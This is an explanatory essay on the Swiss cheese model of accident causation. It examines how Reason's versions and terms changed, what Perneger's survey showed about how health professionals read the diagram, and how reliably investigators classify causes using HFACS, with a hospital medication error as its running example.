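# Are latent conditions and holes too vague to test? The Swiss cheese model and layered defenses for AI

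## What do slices, holes and latent conditions stand for?

The Swiss cheese model is a way of explaining accidents in organizations that have several defenses against them, such as hospitals, airlines and nuclear power stations. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it with a few collaborators between the late 1980s and 2000. In the model, each defense is like a slice of Swiss cheese that stops most hazards but has holes. A hazard gets through and does harm only when the holes in the slices line up. Accident investigators use the model, health services teach it to their staff, and people who build AI systems have borrowed its central idea that several imperfect safeguards together can be much better than any one of them.

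Critics complain that nobody has said exactly what the slices and holes are. How right they are depends partly on the version of the model, because Reason drew it several times and changed what the parts stood for.

### The parts, in one hospital case

Suppose a hospital buys two injectable drugs from the same supplier because that supplier has never run out of stock. The ampoules are the same size, and their labels are nearly the same color. One night, two nurses are looking after a ward that should have four. One reaches for the first drug and picks up the second. The hospital requires a second nurse to check every injection beforehand, but her colleague is busy at the far end of the ward and signs the sheet without looking. The patient gets the wrong drug and nearly dies.

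The hazard is whatever can cause harm, here a powerful drug that this patient should not have. The loss is the harm itself. The defenses stand between the hazard and the loss. Writers on safety also call them barriers, safeguards or layers. Reason (2000), in *Human error* in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), sorted defenses into those that engineers build in (alarms, automatic shutdowns), those that rely on people (anesthetists, pilots, control room operators) and those that depend on procedures. The ward has at least two defenses: a printed label that distinguishes one drug from another, and the second nurse's check.

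An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system. It affects the defenses immediately and usually briefly. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) divides these acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Slips, such as picking up the wrong ampoule, and lapses are failures to carry out a sound plan correctly, while mistakes are errors in the plan itself. Violations are a matter of motivation, as when someone knowingly breaks a rule by signing for a check that never took place.

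Latent conditions are features of design, management or resources that may exist in an organization for years before they contribute to any harm. Reason compared them to pathogens that live in the body without making it ill. In his 2000 article, he described two kinds of effect. Latent conditions can produce workplace conditions that provoke errors, such as time pressure, fatigue and understaffing. They can also leave lasting weaknesses in the defenses, such as alarms that nobody trusts. The missing nurses on the ward are an error-provoking condition. The look-alike ampoules are harder to classify, because they constantly weaken the label as a defense and also make a slip more likely.

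A hole is a weakness in a defense. Reason held that holes come from active failures and latent conditions, and that harm nearly always involves a combination of the two. Unlike the holes in cheese, these holes open, close and move. For example, the second check had a hole that night that may not have been there the night before.

Reason's approach to prevention relied on latent conditions. He argued that people can seldom foresee the particular slip a tired nurse will make, but they can find and fix the conditions behind it before anyone gets hurt. This only works if a safety manager can recognize a latent condition before it contributes to an accident.

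### How the drawing changed

Reason started from everyday slips, such as the time he spooned cat food into a teapot. While writing his 1990 book, also called *Human Error*, he came to think that you have to say what should go right in an organization before you can say what went wrong. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model that draws on conversations with the people involved, traces the first sketch to an evening in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a row of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. Wreathall brought the nuclear industry's idea of defense in depth, which means placing several protections one behind another so that no single breakdown releases the danger.

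The planes, however, represented a whole organization, and only the last one stood for its protections. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, a paper for the Royal Society, listed five elements that any productive organization needs. Decision makers set the goals and divide up the money and the people. Line management carries out their strategy in each department. Preconditions include reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce. Productive activities are the work itself. Defenses are the safeguards against foreseeable injury or damage. Reason drew each element as a plane and linked it to the human failings that belong there. Unsafe acts were the failings linked to productive activities.

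In a 1993 version, Reason added a separate arrow from management decisions straight to the defenses. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he had been reading accident reports, including the one on the space shuttle Challenger, and had seen that a catastrophe could happen without any unsafe act at the front line. A 1995 version, in a collective book on aviation maintenance, ran from top to bottom and had two routes to an accident, one through human error and the other through the failure of barriers. That version seems to have been forgotten. In a 1997 book for safety practitioners, Reason reduced the diagram to hazards, defenses and losses. He no longer named the defenses, explaining that the productive and protective parts of a system are often very hard to tell apart, since a pilot or a train driver, for example, does the work and also guards against its dangers.

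Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the Swiss cheese image to Reason in the early 1990s. Reason used it in earnest in 2000, in a BMJ article for medical readers who knew less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power did. The drawing has slices, holes, an arrow running through them and two labels, "Hazards" and "Losses". It drops the causal pathways of the earlier versions and their distinction between active failures and latent conditions, which Reason explained in the article but did not draw.

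The table follows Reason's own texts for 1990 and 2000, and Larouzee and Le Coze's comparison for 1995 and 1997.

| Version | What a slice is | What a hole is | Where an unsafe act appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, Royal Society paper | An element of production, from decision makers to defenses | A human failing in that element | On its own plane, productive activities |
| 1995, aviation book | No row of slices; defenses are one element among several | A failure on the barrier route | On the separate human error route |
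| 1997, practitioners' book | A defense, with no name | A weakness in a defense | In a triangle of contributing factors, apart from the defenses |
| 2000, BMJ article | A defensive layer: engineered, human or procedural | A weakness that an active failure or a latent condition has opened | Not in the drawing; in the text, one of two sources of holes |

The two schemes give different counts of the holes on the ward. On the 1990 scheme there is at least one in each of the five planes. Senior managers left nursing posts vacant, the roster did not make up for it, the nurses on duty were hurried, one of them took the wrong ampoule, and the check did not happen. On the 2000 scheme the slices are the label and the check, and there are two holes. The vacant posts are now a condition that makes holes more likely, rather than a hole themselves.

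If only the label and the check count as layers, the nurse's slip in taking the wrong ampoule releases the hazard and is not a hole. But Reason's 2000 list of layers includes people, so the nurse's own care could equally count as a third layer, with her slip as a hole in it. Nothing in the article settles this, and his 1997 remark about pilots suggests that he did not think there was always a clear answer.

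On a sympathetic reading, roughly that of Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason was refining his picture as he learned more from industry, and he simplified it for a new audience. His 1990 map of an organization and his 2000 map of its defenses can both be accurate. Both fit a case in which vacant posts led to hurried nurses, who then skipped a check. This seems right as far as it goes, but a hole in the 1990 version is a different kind of thing from a hole in the 2000 version, and people still use the same word for both.

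Current patient safety guidance differs on what a slice is. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe barriers that break down or are missing at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and organizational influences. This is close to the 1990 scheme, although they call it the Swiss cheese model. In *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a slice is a precaution against one particular hazard. For surgery on the wrong part of the body, the slices include a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet. A guide from NHS Wales suggests that a slice could be culture, education or training. A researcher could check hospital records to find out how often surgeons signed the site. It is much less clear what it would mean for a culture to fail on a particular day, or how anyone would count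 the times it worked.

The Welsh guide also describes the holes as random in position and size. This is hard to reconcile with Reason's view that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and originate upstream in the organization.

### From latent error to latent condition

The name for the long-standing factor also changed more than once. In *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of the 1990 book, Reason contrasted latent errors with active errors. In the Royal Society paper of the same year, he wrote of latent and active failures. He returned to "latent errors" in 1993, and by 1997 he had replaced both "latent errors" and "latent failures" with "latent conditions".

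The last change followed Wreathall's advice. Wreathall told Larouzee in an interview that a decision can create a latent condition without being an error. For example, the hospital's decision to buy both drugs from the firm that never runs out was sensible, and a committee with the same facts might well make it again, but it put two nearly identical ampoules in the same cupboard. By 2000 Reason was writing that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken "but they need not be".

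The definition changed along with the word. The Royal Society paper defines latent failures as decisions or actions whose damaging consequences lie dormant, whereas in the BMJ article latent conditions arise from decisions. So on the older definition the latent failure is the purchase of the ampoules, and on the newer one the latent condition is the pair of ampoules in the cupboard. The newer definition is easier to check, since an inspector can open a cupboard more easily than she can reconstruct what a committee had in mind. But it is not obvious what it would exclude. Calling something an error implies that somebody fell short of a standard, while calling it a condition doesn't, and Reason himself wrote that all strategic decisions have the potential to introduce pathogens.

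The word "condition" also distinguishes a factor from a cause in the everyday sense, the event that sets something off. The ampoules had looked alike for years while thousands of injections went well. On the night of the accident, someone reached into the wrong place and a signature was given. Reason wrote in 1990 that accidents happen when several factors combine, each necessary and none sufficient, with the latent ones already present when a local trigger occurs. Calling the packaging a condition of this accident therefore means that the accident would not have happened without it. That claim is about one night, and it does not show that look-alike packaging makes such accidents likely. Supporting the broader claim would require comparing wards that have the packaging with wards that do not.

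The early evidence for latent failures did not distinguish between these. In the Royal Society paper, Reason used an analysis in which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. Of the causes, 52 percent were human performance problems, 33 percent were design deficiencies and 7 percent were manufacturing deficiencies. Reason concluded that at least 92 percent of the causes were man-made and that operators had initiated only about 8 percent.

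He does not show how he calculated the 8 percent, but he may have derived it from the analysts' finding that 16 percent of the human performance problems were failures to follow procedures, since 16 percent of 52 is a little over 8. If so, the result depends heavily on how the analysts labeled the problems. They put another 18 percent of the human performance problems under lack of knowledge or training. A nurse who takes the wrong ampoule because nobody told her about the new packaging would fall under that heading and so would not count toward the operators' share, although she took the ampoule herself. Because the figures cover only events that had already happened, with causes sorted by one group of analysts, they are little guide to how common poor procedures or inadequate training were at plants where nothing went wrong.

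### Three separate complaints

This history gives rise to three complaints that are easy to confuse, but an answer to one may not answer the others.

The most basic objection is that the terms are undefined. Larouzee and Le Coze discuss several critics who object that the drawing gives its users no way to apply slices and holes to a real workplace. Reason himself wrote in 1990 that the terms of the pathogen metaphor were "still unacceptably vague". This matters because the metaphor came with a claim about quantity, that the more latent failures a system contains, the more likely an accident is. Testing that claim requires counting latent failures, but Reason also held that a single general failing, such as deficient training, can show itself in many particular ways. Short staffing on a ward could count as one latent condition or as one for every shift that lacks a nurse, and without a rule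 for counting, two hospitals cannot be compared.

A separate complaint is that users disagree about what the model's parts mean, as Thomas Perneger found when he surveyed health professionals in 2005. People can still agree on how to apply a vague term. They sort chairs from stools fairly reliably without defining either, and investigators with shared training might likewise agree on what counts as a hole. Two people may also apply a written definition differently, so testing agreement requires giving investigators the same cases and comparing their answers.

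Another complaint is that no finding could count against the model. Suppose the hospital defines a hole in the second check as any month when nurses skip it more than once in fifty injections, and two auditors always reach the same count. The term now has a definition that its users agree on. But if a patient is harmed after a month with no such hole, an investigator can still blame another slice or an older decision. If nobody is harmed after a month with many skipped checks, the investigator can say that the holes did not line up. Reason and his co-authors conceded in 2006 that no crucial experiment could reject the model, and added that they had never intended it as a scientific model of that sort.

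## Do health professionals read the diagram the same way?

In April 2000, the safety expert Ronald Westrum told a US government committee on blood safety that Reason's model had become "the common language through which complex accidents can be understood". He recalled a conference where six speakers in a row had shown a Swiss cheese diagram. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) asked people who work on the quality of health care what each part of the diagram meant to them, to find out whether they understood it the same way.

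### The survey

In October 2004, Perneger handed out paper questionnaires at a journal's booth at an international conference on health care quality in Amsterdam. He also posted the questionnaire online, with links from the journal and from the society that ran the conference. He collected 159 usable questionnaires from volunteers, 48 at the conference and 111 online. He analyzed only the 85 from people who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model, because he wanted to know how people who think they know it understand it. These 85 people came from 31 countries, and about three quarters of them had worked in quality management in the previous five years.

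Perneger showed each respondent the drawing from Reason's BMJ article with its two labels hidden, so they had to rely on memory or guesswork. The questionnaire had five questions with five statements each, and people could tick as many statements as they liked. Respondents were told that there were no right or wrong answers, but Perneger counted 11 statements as compatible with the model and 12 as incompatible, and left two ambiguous ones out of the score.

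| Question | Statement | Fits the model, on Perneger's key | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a slice? | A barrier that protects patients from harm | Yes | 71.8% |
| | A defense that prevents an error | Yes | 61.2% |
| | A procedure that alleviates the consequences of an error | Yes | 16.5% |
| | A health care professional | Sometimes | 16.5% |
| | A root cause of an error | No | 10.6% |
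| What is a hole? | A weakness in defenses against error | Yes | 63.5% |
| | An opportunity for error | Yes | 62.4% |
| | A latent error | Yes | 32.9% |
| | An unsafe act | Yes | 20.0% |
| | A loss due to an error | No | 5.9% |
| What is the arrow? | The series of events leading to a medical error | Sometimes | 60.0% |
| | The path from hazard to patient harm | Yes | 48.2% |
| | The patient's trajectory through the health care system | No | 34.1% |
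| | A latent error turning into an active error | No | 28.2% |
| | A transfer of energy that injures a patient | No | 2.4% |
| Where is an active error? | The alignment of holes | No | 32.9% |
| | One of the holes | Yes | 30.6% |
| | The arrow itself | No | 28.2% |
| | The tip of the arrow | No | 28.2% |
| | The base of the arrow | No | 11.8% |
| How can we make care safer? | Plug a hole | Yes | 89.4% |
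| | Add a slice | Yes | 31.8% |
| | Remove a slice | No | 7.1% |
| | Make all slices thinner | No | 7.1% |
| | Add a hole | No | 1.2% |

Most respondents knew that a slice is a barrier and a hole is a weakness. But when Perneger asked where an active error appears in the diagram, their answers were spread almost evenly over four of the five options. On the hospital ward with the look-alike ampoules, the nurse makes an active error when she picks up the wrong drug. Her error is one more weakness in the defenses if it is a hole, the danger that the defenses should have stopped if it is the arrow, and the last step before the harm, or the harm itself, if it is the tip of the arrow. The most popular answer, the alignment of holes, is the hardest to apply because it equates the nurse's error with the whole accident.

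The answers about safety are also puzzling. Nearly nine in ten respondents would plug a hole, but fewer than a third would add a slice. Yet the usual argument for layers is that another imperfect one still stops some of what gets past the rest. Perneger treated the blank boxes as misunderstandings, and some may have been. But his question was about making health care safer, and a person could understand the drawing and still doubt that one more check would help. For example, if a ward required a third signature for every injection, the first two nurses might look less carefully.

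Training materials differ on this too. The NHS Wales guide tells staff to make the holes as small and as infrequent as possible. A patient safety module from Duke University recommends fewer and smaller holes and also as many defenses as possible.

### How much did they agree?

Perneger's respondents gave an average of 15.3 "correct" answers out of 23, or 66.5 percent. Random guessing would have averaged 11.5. He concluded that they did better than chance but were far from a consensus.

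The average score of 66.5 percent overstates how well informed respondents were. Perneger counted an incompatible statement as a correct answer if the respondent left it blank, so a person who ticked nothing would have scored 12 out of 23. The average respondent scored only 3.3 points more than that, ticking 5.3 of the 11 compatible statements and 2.0 of the 12 incompatible ones. Six of the incompatible statements, such as adding a hole to make care safer, were each ticked by no more than 11 percent of respondents. Leaving those six blank contributed about 5.7 points to the average of 15.3.

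Respondents clearly knew something about the model, however. Almost three quarters of their ticks on scored statements went to those compatible with it, which make up slightly less than half of the list.

Another problem with the score is that it measures agreement with Perneger, while Westrum's claim about a common language is that users of the model agree with one another. Perneger's counts allow a rough check of Westrum's claim. Two respondents match on a statement if both ticked it or both left it blank. Across all 25 statements, two randomly chosen respondents would match 67 percent of the time. If people had ticked just as many boxes without reading the statements, they would have matched 56 percent of the time.

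The table below shows the same comparison for each question, next to Perneger's average scores. His two ambiguous statements are included in the matches but not in the scores.

| Question | Average score | Score for a blank page | How often two respondents match | Matches if nobody read the statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 2.4 of 4 | 1 | 67% | 54% |
| Hole | 2.7 of 5 | 1 | 63% | 53% |
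| Arrow | 2.8 of 4 | 3 | 62% | 55% |
| Active error | 3.3 of 5 | 4 | 62% | 61% |
| Making care safer | 4.1 of 5 | 3 | 82% | 60% |

The average respondent scored lower on the questions about the arrow and active errors than someone who left every box blank would have. Respondents also agreed with one another about active errors barely more often than if they had ticked boxes at random. They agreed much more about how to make care safer, mainly because almost everyone chose to plug a hole and almost nobody chose the three options that would weaken the defenses.

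### Were the wrong answers wrong?

Perneger's answer key is open to dispute. He counted "an unsafe act" as a correct description of a hole, and only 20 percent of respondents ticked it. But in the BMJ article, an unsafe act opens a hole. A respondent who remembered this might tick "a weakness in defenses", leave "an unsafe act" blank and lose a point. The same respondent might lose another point by not placing an active error at one of the holes.

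Other answers that Perneger marked wrong fit older diagrams. He notes that in a diagram Reason published in a medical journal in 1995, defenses come into play only after someone makes an error or breaks a rule. The base of the arrow is a sensible place for an active error in that version. In the 1990 version, poor decisions by managers lead to unsafe acts further down the line, so a respondent who had learned it could reasonably describe the arrow as a latent error turning into an active one. Perneger accepts that this history makes the varied answers easier to understand.

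The questionnaire may also have confused respondents by using the older term "latent error". In a note to his results, Perneger defines a latent error as a failure of system design that makes harm more likely, which is narrower than a "latent condition". A vacant nursing post is a latent condition, but few people would call it a failure of design.

Perneger reclassified two statements in his answer key as ambiguous after advice from other experts. He had originally marked "a health care professional" as a wrong answer for a slice, and "the series of events leading to a medical error" as a wrong answer for the arrow. The experts told him that a professional can be a barrier if her main job is to prevent errors or harm, and that the error and the harm sometimes coincide, as when a surgeon operates on the wrong site.

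The change makes little difference to the total score. Respondents would have scored about 66 percent on the original key, and about 64 percent if Perneger had counted both statements as right. It matters more for the arrow question, because "the series of events" was the most popular answer. Under the original key, 60 percent of respondents got the arrow wrong, but the experts thought their answer was sometimes acceptable.

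The result on active errors is more reliable because it does not depend on which answer is counted as correct. No option attracted more than a third of respondents, so at least two thirds did not choose the right one, whichever it is.

The respondents were volunteers, and Perneger thought they were probably more interested and better informed than their colleagues. If so, the wider profession may understand the drawing less well. But people filling in a form at a conference booth may tick one good statement and move on, so a blank box does not always mean that they reject the statement. Perneger also had not tested the questionnaire's reliability. If the same person would have given different answers a week later, some of the apparent disagreement is noise.

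Perneger found that neither familiarity with the model nor experience in quality management, risk management or safety science predicted the score. But his comparison, between 45 people who were very familiar with the model and 40 who were quite familiar, was too small to show that knowing it better makes no difference. Given how widely the scores varied, a real difference of one point between groups of that size would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. One point is a large difference here, because the average respondent scored only 3.3 points more than a blank questionnaire would. A comparison with the 74 people who said they knew the model less well would be more useful, but Perneger left them out of the analysis.

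### Does the drawing itself mislead people?

Perneger suspected that the 2000 drawing had become too simple. He preferred the 1995 and 1997 versions, which show more of what leads up to an accident, but he did not test whether people understand them better.

Researchers seem to have done little further work on this question for a long time. In *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) still described observers' perceptions of the drawing as "uncharted territory". They report no new data but suggest several ways the drawing might mislead. The slices are all the same size, which could suggest that every barrier protects equally well. They stand in a row, so a reader might think that moving one up or down would prevent an accident by misaligning its holes. The drawing is also static, whereas Reason thought of the holes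 as constantly shifting.

Their most promising idea is that the shape of the holes could explain why so few of Perneger's respondents knew that a hole might be a latent error or an unsafe act. In the 1990 version, Reason drew latent failures as darker ellipses and active failures as rounder, lighter ones, but in the 2000 drawing the holes all look alike. The idea would be easy to test by showing one group the ordinary drawing and another group a copy with two kinds of hole, then asking both where an active error appears. If the shape matters, far more people in the second group should choose a hole.

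Bracco and Ivaldi also suggest that solid-looking slices make people think of physical barriers and overlook procedures. They cite a study whose participants understood the slices but did not recognize safety procedures as barriers, because procedures seemed too abstract. Perneger's survey results look similar. Only 16.5 percent of respondents ticked the statement about a procedure that alleviates the consequences of an error, while 61.2 percent ticked the one about a defense that prevents an error. But he did not ask people why they left a box blank, and the two statements differ in more than whether they mention a procedure. Respondents may have had no difficulty with procedures but thought that a slice has to stop an error from happening.

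### Experts who correct each other

In *Understanding the "Swiss Cheese Model" and Its Application to Patient Safety*, Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues (2022), who specialize in the model, try to clear up confusion about it for patient safety professionals who investigate incidents. They say that people often misunderstand the theory behind the drawing and that some authors have wrongly dismissed it as an oversimplification. Their paper is a review of the theory, not a survey, so it doesn't show how common any misunderstanding is.

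Wiegmann and colleagues also differ from Perneger in treating the slices as the four levels of an organization and a failed barrier as a hole, whereas Perneger treats each slice as a barrier. A nurse who had learned the four levels well might leave "a barrier that protects patients from harm" blank and lose a point under Perneger's answer key. The four-level version also reaches ordinary practitioners, for example through *Thinking of Swiss Cheese* (2022), a blog post on a site about quality investigations. The post adds that several failures at the same level can interact, which the usual picture of an arrow passing through one hole per slice does not show.

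Reason's supporters say his leading critics also misread the model. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins 2023), a contribution to a volume in Reason's honor, is subtitled "How the Critics Got the Swiss Cheese Model Wrong". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, wrote in 2011 that the model treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the final event is the accident and that she has mistaken a cause for its consequence. If they are right, she made much the same mistake as the 28.2 percent of Perneger's respondents who put an active error at the tip of the arrow.

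Read more charitably, she may have meant that the unsafe act is the last thing anyone does before the defenses fail. That is close to the 1990 diagram, in which unsafe acts come immediately before the defenses. So this argument may be partly about which diagram each side has in mind.

### Is it a problem if people disagree?

Perneger argued that people need common terms to communicate effectively, and that a shared culture of safety will be hard to achieve until most of those involved agree on what the Swiss cheese model means. He was especially worried that people use the model's name without realizing that others mean something else by it.

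Larouzee and Le Coze accept his findings but draw a different conclusion. They call the drawing a boundary object, a term from sociology for something that people with different backgrounds can interpret in their own ways and still use to coordinate their work. For example, a bus planner and a flood engineer look for different things on a street map, but they can both point to the same junction. Larouzee and Le Coze argue that managers, regulators and front-line staff can likewise all use the Swiss cheese drawing, and that this flexibility made it so successful.

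Some of Perneger's results fit this view. His respondents disagreed about where to put an error, yet 89.4 percent found the model very or quite useful, and the same share would plug a hole. But agreeing to plug holes doesn't help much if people have different holes in mind. After the accident on the ward, a manager might decide the hole was the nurse's carelessness and send her on a course, while a pharmacist might decide it was the label and look for another supplier. Both would say they had plugged the hole, and they might not notice that they disagreed about what it was.

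The model's popularity does not show that health professionals read the diagram the same way either. Bracco and Ivaldi describe a study of how safety practitioners and researchers choose their methods. Usability accounted for 54 percent of responses, while only 27 percent of respondents mentioned validity. People may keep using the diagram because it is easy to explain, whether or not it helps them work together.

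Larouzee and Le Coze leave open the empirical question of how the model can help when people understand it differently. An experiment could answer at least part of it. Researchers could form teams of a nurse, a pharmacist, a manager and an engineer, and give every team the same incident file. Along with the file, some teams would get the bare drawing, some the drawing with a page of definitions, and the rest only a timeline. Before the discussion, each member would privately mark the slices, the holes and the active error. Afterward, each would privately write down what the team had decided and who was supposed to do it. The researchers could then check how well these accounts matched and how many of the problems in the file each team had found.

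If the drawing works as a boundary object, teams with the bare drawing should do better than teams with the timeline, even when their members marked it very differently. If its looseness is an advantage, they should also do at least as well as the teams with definitions. If Perneger's worry is justified, the teams whose members marked the drawing most differently should instead give the most conflicting accounts of what they had decided, and the page of definitions should help.

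A good result for the bare drawing would show that it is useful in a meeting, but holes would be no easier to count.

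## Do trained investigators find the same holes?

Several critics have complained that Reason left his terms undefined. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) credited Reason with revolutionizing how people think about accidents, but objected that "the theory never defines what the 'holes in the cheese' really are", at least for everyday operations. In 2002 the safety researcher Sidney Dekker wrote that the analogy doesn't explain what the holes consist of, why they are there, why they change over time, or how they line up. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Luxhøj and Kauffeld added in 2003 that practitioners have to interpret and adapt the model themselves, and that the result may be of little use in practice.

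Shappell and Wiegmann wanted definitions of the holes so that investigators could recognize them. Dekker also wanted an explanation of how holes arise and combine, which definitions would not provide.

Reason replied in 2006, with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès, that the model was meant to be general and that local investigators were supposed to fill in the detail. This answer is fair but incomplete. A hospital and a nuclear power station have different defenses, so a single list of holes for both would be either enormous or very vague. Reason's model is also not the only one with this problem. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) concerns a rival method of accident analysis that also came without a scheme for classifying findings, which may have slowed its adoption by practitioners.

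But Reason's reply works only if different investigators would fill in roughly the same detail. Otherwise, what a hospital fixes after an accident depends on who investigated it.

### Turning holes into categories

Shappell and Wiegmann's own remedy was the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a list of the kinds of hole an investigator might find. They developed it from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with material from the army, the air force and civilian agencies. It has the same four levels that Wiegmann and colleagues use for their slices, from unsafe acts up to organizational influences. The 2000 version divided these into 17 categories. Later versions have 19 because they add the physical and technological environments to the preconditions for unsafe acts.

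Suppose an investigator on the hospital ward writes that the first nurse took the wrong ampoule. An analyst coding this finding first chooses a level. The nurse was dealing directly with the patient and her action led straight to the harm, so this is an unsafe act. The analyst then decides whether the act was an error or a violation. The nurse did not mean to break any rules, so it was an error.

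Last, the analyst chooses the type of error. If the nurse meant to take the right drug and her attention slipped, she made a skill-based error. If nobody had told her about the new packaging and she deliberately took the ampoule with the color she was used to, she carried out a bad plan correctly, which is a decision error. If she misread the label because the light was poor, she made a perceptual error. The words "took the wrong ampoule" fit all three, so the analyst has to guess unless they can find out what the nurse saw and thought.

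The second nurse, who signed without looking, committed a violation. Shappell and Wiegmann call it routine if it was a habit that people in authority tolerated, and exceptional if it was an isolated departure. Her action that night is the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know what happened on other nights. They also say that anyone who identifies a routine violation must, by definition, look further up for the supervisors who are not enforcing the rule. Because this category prompts a search for another hole at a higher level, it may account for some of the statistical links that researchers report between the levels.

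The vacant nursing posts are even harder to classify. An analyst could put them under resource management, which covers how senior managers allocate people and money, or under organizational process, which includes work schedules and time pressure. If the ward manager drew up a roster that she knew had too few nurses, the analyst might choose "planned inappropriate operations", a category of unsafe supervision.

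HFACS has no category for a failed defense. Shappell and Wiegmann's diagram includes failed or absent defenses, but their classification covers only the four levels behind them. An analyst would record the skipped check as the nurse's violation, not as a failed defense. HFACS therefore defines holes roughly as Reason did in his 1990 diagram. A hospital that thinks of its slices as safeguards, as in his 2000 article, would still have to decide what counts as a hole in each one.

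### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of findings that two analysts put in the same category. Its weakness is that people can agree by luck. Suppose two analysts sort 40 findings into unsafe acts and everything else, with these results:

| | Analyst B: unsafe act | Analyst B: another level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst A: unsafe act** | 24 | 4 | 28 |
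| **Analyst A: another level** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The two investigators agree on 32 of the 40 findings, or 80 percent. But each calls 70 percent of the findings unsafe acts. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "unsafe act" for 49 percent of the findings (0.7 × 0.7) and "another level" for 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so they would have agreed on 58 percent by chance.

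Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the analysts could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers disagree about how high kappa should be. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, 0.52 is "moderate" and anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a similar measure called alpha, asks for at least 0.80 and treats results between 0.67 and 0.79 as tentative.

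Correcting for chance agreement matters less when there are many categories. Two people choosing at random among 19 equally common categories would agree only about 5 percent of the time, so percentage agreement and kappa are close.

### What happened when people tried it

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai's 2013 doctoral dissertation at Clemson University, reviews encouraging results reported by the system's developers. In the largest study, five raters classified more than 6,000 causal factors from 2,500 general aviation accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72. Li and Harris, who were not on the development team, later studied 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist classified the causes, with kappas from 0.44 to 0.83. Their percentage agreement was higher, from 72 to 96.4 percent.

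Agreement was much lower in a 2010 Australian study by Olsen and Shorrock, which Ergai also describes. Eleven air traffic control officers coded two incident reports using a version of HFACS adapted for the Australian Defence Force. They agreed on the category 39.9 percent of the time, and on the more detailed codes within each category 19.8 percent of the time.

Olsen and Shorrock also had four people code five reports twice, between 4 and 20 months apart. They matched their own earlier categories only 36.2 to 46.2 percent of the time, about as low as the agreement between officers in the other test. Differences in background or opinion between the coders can't explain that. It seems more likely that the reports could reasonably be coded in several ways and that people chose differently each time, although four coders are too few to be sure.

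When coders work from a whole report, they may disagree because one noticed a causal factor that another missed, which would not be a fault in the HFACS categories. Olsen removed this difficulty in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), a study of military air traffic control (ATC). According to Ergai, Olsen picked out the causal factors from 14 incident reports beforehand, so the coders only had to classify them. Four controllers still agreed on the category 36.1 percent of the time, and three human factors specialists agreed 34.5 percent of the time. Agreement on which of the four levels applied was higher, at 64.8 percent for the controllers and 56.4 percent for the specialists.

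Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) reported a much larger test, which Ergai's dissertation covers in detail. In the test, 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day HFACS course each classified 95 statements from real accident records, five for each category. One statement was that the captain of the fishing vessel Katmai chose to keep fishing despite forecasts of severe weather.

On average, two coders chose the same level for 84.8 percent of the statements and the same category for 68.7 percent. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.79 and 0.67. When 59 of the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier answers slightly more than with one another.

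Agreement on individual statements varied widely around the average. On 37 of the 95 statements, at least nine in ten coders chose the same category. On six, fewer than half chose the most common category. On the statement with the least agreement, coders used 11 categories across all four levels, and 22.4 percent chose the most common one.

### Why the results differ so much

Ergai's coders agreed about twice as often as Olsen's, even though both groups coded findings that someone else had already identified. Training may explain the difference. Olsen's coders taught themselves from a workbook, while Ergai's had two days of instruction and took the test right afterward.

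*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015), a review by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, supports this explanation. They found higher agreement in studies with more training, larger samples and fewer changes to the original framework. In an exchange that followed Burnham's *Letter to the Editor* (2017) the same year, the reviewers said some published levels of agreement were acceptable and others were not, and again pointed to untrained coders, altered versions of the framework and small numbers of cases.

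The evidence on altered versions is mixed. Ergai describes two studies by O'Connor of a version adapted by the US Department of Defense. In one, 22 military officers interviewed a naval officer about an incident involving him and then classified its causes. Their average kappa was 0.76, higher than Ergai's coders achieved with the standard version. In the other, 123 students at a navy aviation safety school identified and classified the causes of two mishaps. Agreement ranged from 53 to 99 percent on categories, but from 24 to 43 percent on the detailed codes. The students agreed more readily about which codes did not apply than about which did, much as Perneger's respondents could match one another by leaving the same boxes blank.

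Ergai's statements were probably also easier to classify than the findings in an ordinary report. She tested them on ten graduate students and revised those that most of the students got wrong or that many found ambiguous. She also split statements that combined several causes. Without these steps, some of the disagreement would have been about her wording. But an investigator on the ward has to work with whatever is in the nurses' accounts and the records, so for that work Ergai's figures are closer to a best case than a typical one.

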